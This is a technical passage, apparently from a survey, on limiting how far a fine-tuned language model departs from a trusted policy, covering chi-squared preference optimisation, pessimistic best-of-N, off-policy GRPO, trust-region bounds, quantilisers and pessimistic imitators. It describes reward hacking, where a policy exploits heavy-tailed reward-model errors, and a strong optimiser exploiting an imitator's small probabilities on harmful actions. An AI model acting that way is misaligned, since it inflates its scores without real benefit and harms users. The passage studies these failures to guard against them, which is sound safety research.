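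Whether this blind spot causes trouble depends on how common very large errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if they are common enough (a heavy-tailed distribution), a policy can earn an arbitrarily high score with no gain in true reward, despite the KL penalty. For example, suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x². Errors above a million then occur once in a trillion answers. A policy that produces such answers one time in a thousand raises its average score by at least 1,000. Its KL divergence is only about 0.02, but its d2 is about a million. With light-tailed errors this cannot happen, and a weak enough KL penalty allows a large gain in true reward. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured looked light-tailed, so the heavy-tailed result is more a warning about future sources of reward than a description of those models.

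### Chi-squared preference optimisation

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) replaced the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which they define as (d2 − 1)/2. Their method changes one line of DPO.

DPO starts from the policy that maximises the true reward minus the KL penalty. For that policy,

r(x,y) = β ln w(x,y) + Z(x),

where x is the prompt, y is the answer and Z is the same for all answers to a prompt. The standard model of human judgements makes the probability that people prefer answer y₊ to y₋ equal to s(r(x,y₊) − r(x,y₋)), where s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Substituting the first equation into this makes Z cancel, so DPO can choose the policy that makes the recorded judgements most likely, without fitting a reward model first.

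The new method penalises both the chi-squared and the KL divergence, which changes ln w to w + ln w. It maximises

Σ ln s( β[w₊ + ln w₊] − β[w₋ + ln w₋] ),

with the difference inside s capped at twice the largest possible reward in either direction. The w term supplies the caution. The logarithm keeps every probability above zero, which the substitution requires.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, a weight can reach e²⁰, or about 485 million, under a KL penalty, but every weight stays below about 21 under the combined penalty.

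The paper shows why this matters with an example that has four possible answers and 1,000 recorded comparisons. There is a 14% chance that neither of the two rare answers appears in the comparisons, and then we cannot tell from the data which of the two is good. The table gives each policy's probabilities at β = 0.05, assuming the fitted reward is higher for the wrong one.

| Answer | Behaviour policy | True reward | Fitted reward | KL penalty | Combined penalty |
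|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, decent | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4% | 99% |
| Common, poor | 49.9% | 0 | 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Rare, good | 0.05% | 1 | 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Rare, bad | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 96% | 0.5% |

The true reward is 0.02 with the KL penalty and 0.50 with the combined penalty. Raising β to 0.2 mostly fixes the KL policy, which then gives the decent answer 91% of the time and the bad one 1%. But it also gives the poor answer 7.5% of the time, even though the data show it is poor. The researchers prove that, on problems of this kind, no choice of β lets DPO match the new method as the number of comparisons grows.

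The general guarantee compares the learned policy with any other policy π*. With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out constants, the learned policy falls short of π* by at most

ε√(d2*) + β·d2* + ε²/β,

where d2* is the d2 of π* and ε² shrinks like 1/n, with n the number of comparisons. The d2 of the learned policy does not appear. The reward model may overrate that policy by about ε√d2, but the penalty subtracts βd2/2, and the difference can never exceed ε²/(2β), however large d2 becomes. The result is single-policy coverage, as in pessimistic value iteration. With the best β, the shortfall is of order ε√(d2*).

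This guarantee limits a shortfall but does not give developers a lower bound they could calculate and check. The best β depends on d2*, which is unknown. ε also contains the factor e^(2R), where R is the largest reward, which is about 22,000 when R = 5. The proof assumes that judgements follow the standard model. The paper shows that no method can have a single-policy guarantee without such a model, for instance if people's preferences can be circular.

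The experiments tuned a billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. The table gives the percentage of summaries that GPT-4o preferred to a baseline, averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | Chi-squared method | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

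The two methods did not differ significantly at the usual setting for DPO (first row). The new method tolerated long training and a weak penalty better than DPO did. Part of this advantage is unsurprising, because adding the chi-squared term makes the penalty stronger at the same β. The results therefore show that the new method is easier to tune, but not that it produces better summaries than well-tuned DPO.

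*Correlated Proxies* (2024) does prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. Rescale the score and the true reward so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the behaviour policy, and let ρ > 0 be their correlation there. The score is then ρ times the true reward plus an unrelated error with standard deviation √(1 − ρ²). Changing the policy can shift the average of that error by at most √((1 − ρ²)(d2 − 1)), so

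gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) · [gain in score − √((1 − ρ²)(d2 − 1))].

The margin is zero when the two policies are the same, as in the bounds on a difference between two policies. With ρ = 0.9 and a gain in score of one standard deviation, the bound guarantees a true gain of 0.43 standard deviations at d2 = 3 and none at d2 = 7. In tasks with many steps, d2 compares how often the two policies visit each state. The resulting method achieved higher true rewards than penalties on action probabilities did in every simulated environment tested, and the chi-squared version often did better than the KL version. However, using the bound as a guarantee requires knowing ρ, the correlation between the score and the true reward, and nobody can observe the true reward directly.

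### Choosing among sampled answers

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use best-of-N sampling when a user asks a question. If no two answers have the same score, the resulting policy has

d2 = N²/(2N − 1),

which is about N/2. If the reward model's error is ε = 0.02, the margin ε√d2 is 0.05 for N = 10 and 0.45 for N = 1,000. Drawing more answers makes it likelier that a good one is among them, but also likelier that a bad one with an inflated score wins.

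Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that this danger is real. For some problems the loss grows at least as fast as ε√N, apart from logarithms. They proposed an alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, which gives each answer the weight

w = max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β),

with λ chosen so that the weights average 1. The method works as follows:

1. Draw N answers and use their scores to calculate λ.
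2. Go through a set of N answers in turn, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight.
3. Return the first accepted answer. If none is accepted, return one more random draw.

Suppose four sampled answers score 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and β = 0.2. Then λ = 0.4 and the weights are 0, 0.5, 1 and 2.5, so the target probabilities are 0%, 12.5%, 25% and 62.5%. Best-of-four would always return the last answer. The new method still favours that answer, but gives some probability to the second and third in case the last answer's score is wrong.

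The guarantee has the same three terms as the one for chi-squared preference optimisation, but here ε is the reward model's error on the given prompt. It holds for every sufficiently large N, so extra computation cannot push performance below a fixed level. No algorithm can guarantee a loss smaller than a constant times ε√(d2*). Users have to tune β because neither ε nor d2* is known.

In tests with a small language model, three sets of questions and four reward models, InferenceTimePessimism had a higher average accuracy than best-of-8,192 in 8 of 12 comparisons. Many of the differences were not statistically significant. The clearest difference was on school mathematics with the weakest reward model, where best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the unassisted model and InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. The test setup favoured InferenceTimePessimism, because the researchers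 tuned β but not N. They suggest that best-of-N did well elsewhere because every answer was either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that a well-chosen N is nearly optimal in that case.

### Training on stale answers

Models that solve mathematics or programming problems often train on rewards from an automatic checker, which removes much of the error in the reward. But training in large systems is still off-policy, because long answers take time to generate and the model has changed by the time it trains on them. The older copy that generated the answers is the behaviour policy. As in other long tasks, exact weights for the whole sequence are useless, because an average squared ratio of only 1.01 per token gives a 4,096-token answer a d2 of about 5 × 10¹⁷.

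GRPO instead clips the ratio for each token, as PPO does. *BAPO* (2025) reports that training becomes unstable and can collapse as the data become staler, so it adjusts the clipping limits during training. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, relaxed the clipping and discarded destabilising updates from badly scored answers. Their method alternates between generating answers and training on them in as few as four large stages. Across five models, it matched or beat ordinary GRPO in about half the time.

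Another method, M2PO, limits the second moment of the importance weights, so it is similar to the d2 penalty. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared it with MinPRO, which also uses the ratios of the tokens before the current one. On very stale data, MinPRO scored 1.4 points higher on average. The evidence for all these methods is that training stays stable and the trained models score well. They borrow the idea of limiting weights but don't certify the resulting policy's performance.

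Some recent methods drop the importance weights altogether. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, studied an objective that raises the log-probability of answers with a high advantage A and subtracts (β/2)(ln w)². At its optimum,

ln w + τw = A/β,

where τ is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. When τ = 1, the left-hand side is the same expression, w + ln w, as in chi-squared preference optimisation. For A/β = 5 the weight is then 3.7, compared with 148 when τ = 0, which corresponds to a pure KL penalty. A negative τ makes the policy even more aggressive.

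In this objective, adding a constant to every advantage changes τ. The formula in an existing method, OAPL, gives a τ of zero or less, and its developers made it stable in practice by using two different values of β. Sakhi and colleagues define the advantage as the reward minus the group's average reward, plus β, which guarantees that τ is at least 1. In tests on mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter model, their version stayed stable with answers up to 256 training steps old, while OAPL became erratic or collapsed. However, they tested OAPL with a single β rather than the two values its developers use. They prove only that their method aims at a more cautious policy, and do not give a lower bound on that policy's performance.

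Trust-region methods prove lower bounds on improvement, but the classical penalty grows with the square of the answer's length. For 4,096 tokens, a 0.1% change in the token probabilities gives a penalty of about 17, leaving out constants. A reward between 0 and 1 cannot fall by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative in this case. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives tighter bounds and excludes whole answers on which the two models differ too much. It presents the result as the first meaningful guarantee of steady improvement for long answers. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also adapts the bounds to answers of finite length. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes a similar lower bound for GRPO with a lagged policy. Like the bound behind TRPO, these bounds do not account for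 sampling error, so they are not high-confidence bounds in the sense of Thomas and colleagues.

### Quantilisers and the argument for safety

The research agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) mentions policy updates that are good with high probability as a tool for *safe exploration*, which means learning without taking dangerous actions. The safety tests described earlier serve this purpose when the records include a measure of harm. Even for harms that nobody measured, if a trusted policy rarely causes disasters, a policy that stays close enough to it should rarely cause them either.

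Jessica Taylor's *quantiliser* turns this argument into an algorithm. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the announcement from Taylor's institute, illustrates the problem with a system that is told to win money on the stock market and pays no attention to whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser ranks the actions of a trusted policy by their estimated value and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to the trusted policy's own probabilities. Every action in that fraction has a weight of 1/q and every other action has a weight of 0. For any harm c that is never negative,

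E_quantiliser[c] = E_trusted[w · c] ≤ (1/q) · E_trusted[c].

If the trusted policy causes a disaster once in a million decisions, a quantiliser with q = 1% causes one at most once in 10,000. This limit holds even if nobody knows what the disaster would be.

A quantiliser with q = 1% has a largest weight of 100, a d2 of 100 and a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6. But the protection differs greatly depending on which of these quantities is limited. The table shows how likely the one-in-a-million disaster can become under each limit.

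| Limit on the new policy | Highest possible probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| KL divergence at most 4.6 | 38% |
| d2 at most 100 | 1% |
| Every weight at most 100 | 0.01% |

The d2 limit is weaker than the cap because it allows enormous weights if they are rare enough. Best-of-100 sampling also satisfies the cap, since it can make no answer more than 100 times as likely.

The cap restricts benefits as well as harms. If only one trusted action in a million solves a problem, a quantiliser with q = 1% solves it at most once in 10,000 attempts. The cap also applies to each choice separately, so quantilising 20 successive decisions with q = 50% can multiply the probability of a harmful sequence by 2²⁰, or about a million. The guarantee is much stronger when the algorithm ranks whole plans.

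*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent whose reward sensor is wrong in some states. The agent explores, then picks a random state among those with a high observed reward and stays there. If 100 states qualify and two have false rewards, it has a 2% chance of choosing a false one, whereas an agent that maximises the observed reward may go straight to a false one. The method works only if genuine high-reward states greatly outnumber the false ones.

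### Is closeness to a trusted policy enough?

The argument assumes that the policy the penalty keeps the model close to is safe. For a language model, that policy is usually a network trained to imitate people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that a penalty for deviating from the imitator can fail even when the people it imitates are entirely trustworthy. An imitator that represents its uncertainty accurately gives some probability to actions that people would never take, because its data cannot rule them out. A strong optimiser can find and exploit those actions.

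Suppose that people would never take some harmful action, but an imitator trained on a limited sample of their behaviour gives it a probability of one in a million. A policy that always takes this action has an infinite KL divergence from the human policy, but a divergence of only 13.8 nats from the imitator. If the imitator gives further odd actions a high probability after the first one, continuing to take them adds very little to the divergence.

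A chi-squared penalty or a cap on the weights would discourage this switch much more strongly, because its d2 is a million. But those limits are also relative to the imitator. If the imitator causes harm once in a thousand decisions where people would cause none, a quantiliser with q = 1% could cause it once in ten.

The same paper proposes a remedy that changes the imitator instead of the penalty. A *pessimistic imitator* uses several models of the trusted person that fit the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it, so an action that any model rules out gets zero. Suppose three plausible models give action A probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and action B probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The imitator then gives 0.3 to A and 0.5 to B, and asks the person for help with the remaining probability of 0.2. The paper proves that if the imitator is set to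 be cautious enough, a KL penalty measured from it is at least as strict as one measured from the trusted person.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) had already shown that an imitator of this kind can be safe without reward optimisation. The imitator learns while acting in an environment that never resets, so a single mistake could have permanent consequences. The paper proves an upper bound on the probability of any event that would have been unlikely if the person it imitates had acted throughout.

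However, extreme caution can leave the system unable to act. If the plausible models disagree about everything, every action gets a probability of zero, and any policy that acts has an infinite penalty. The system can then only keep asking for help until it has enough data to act.
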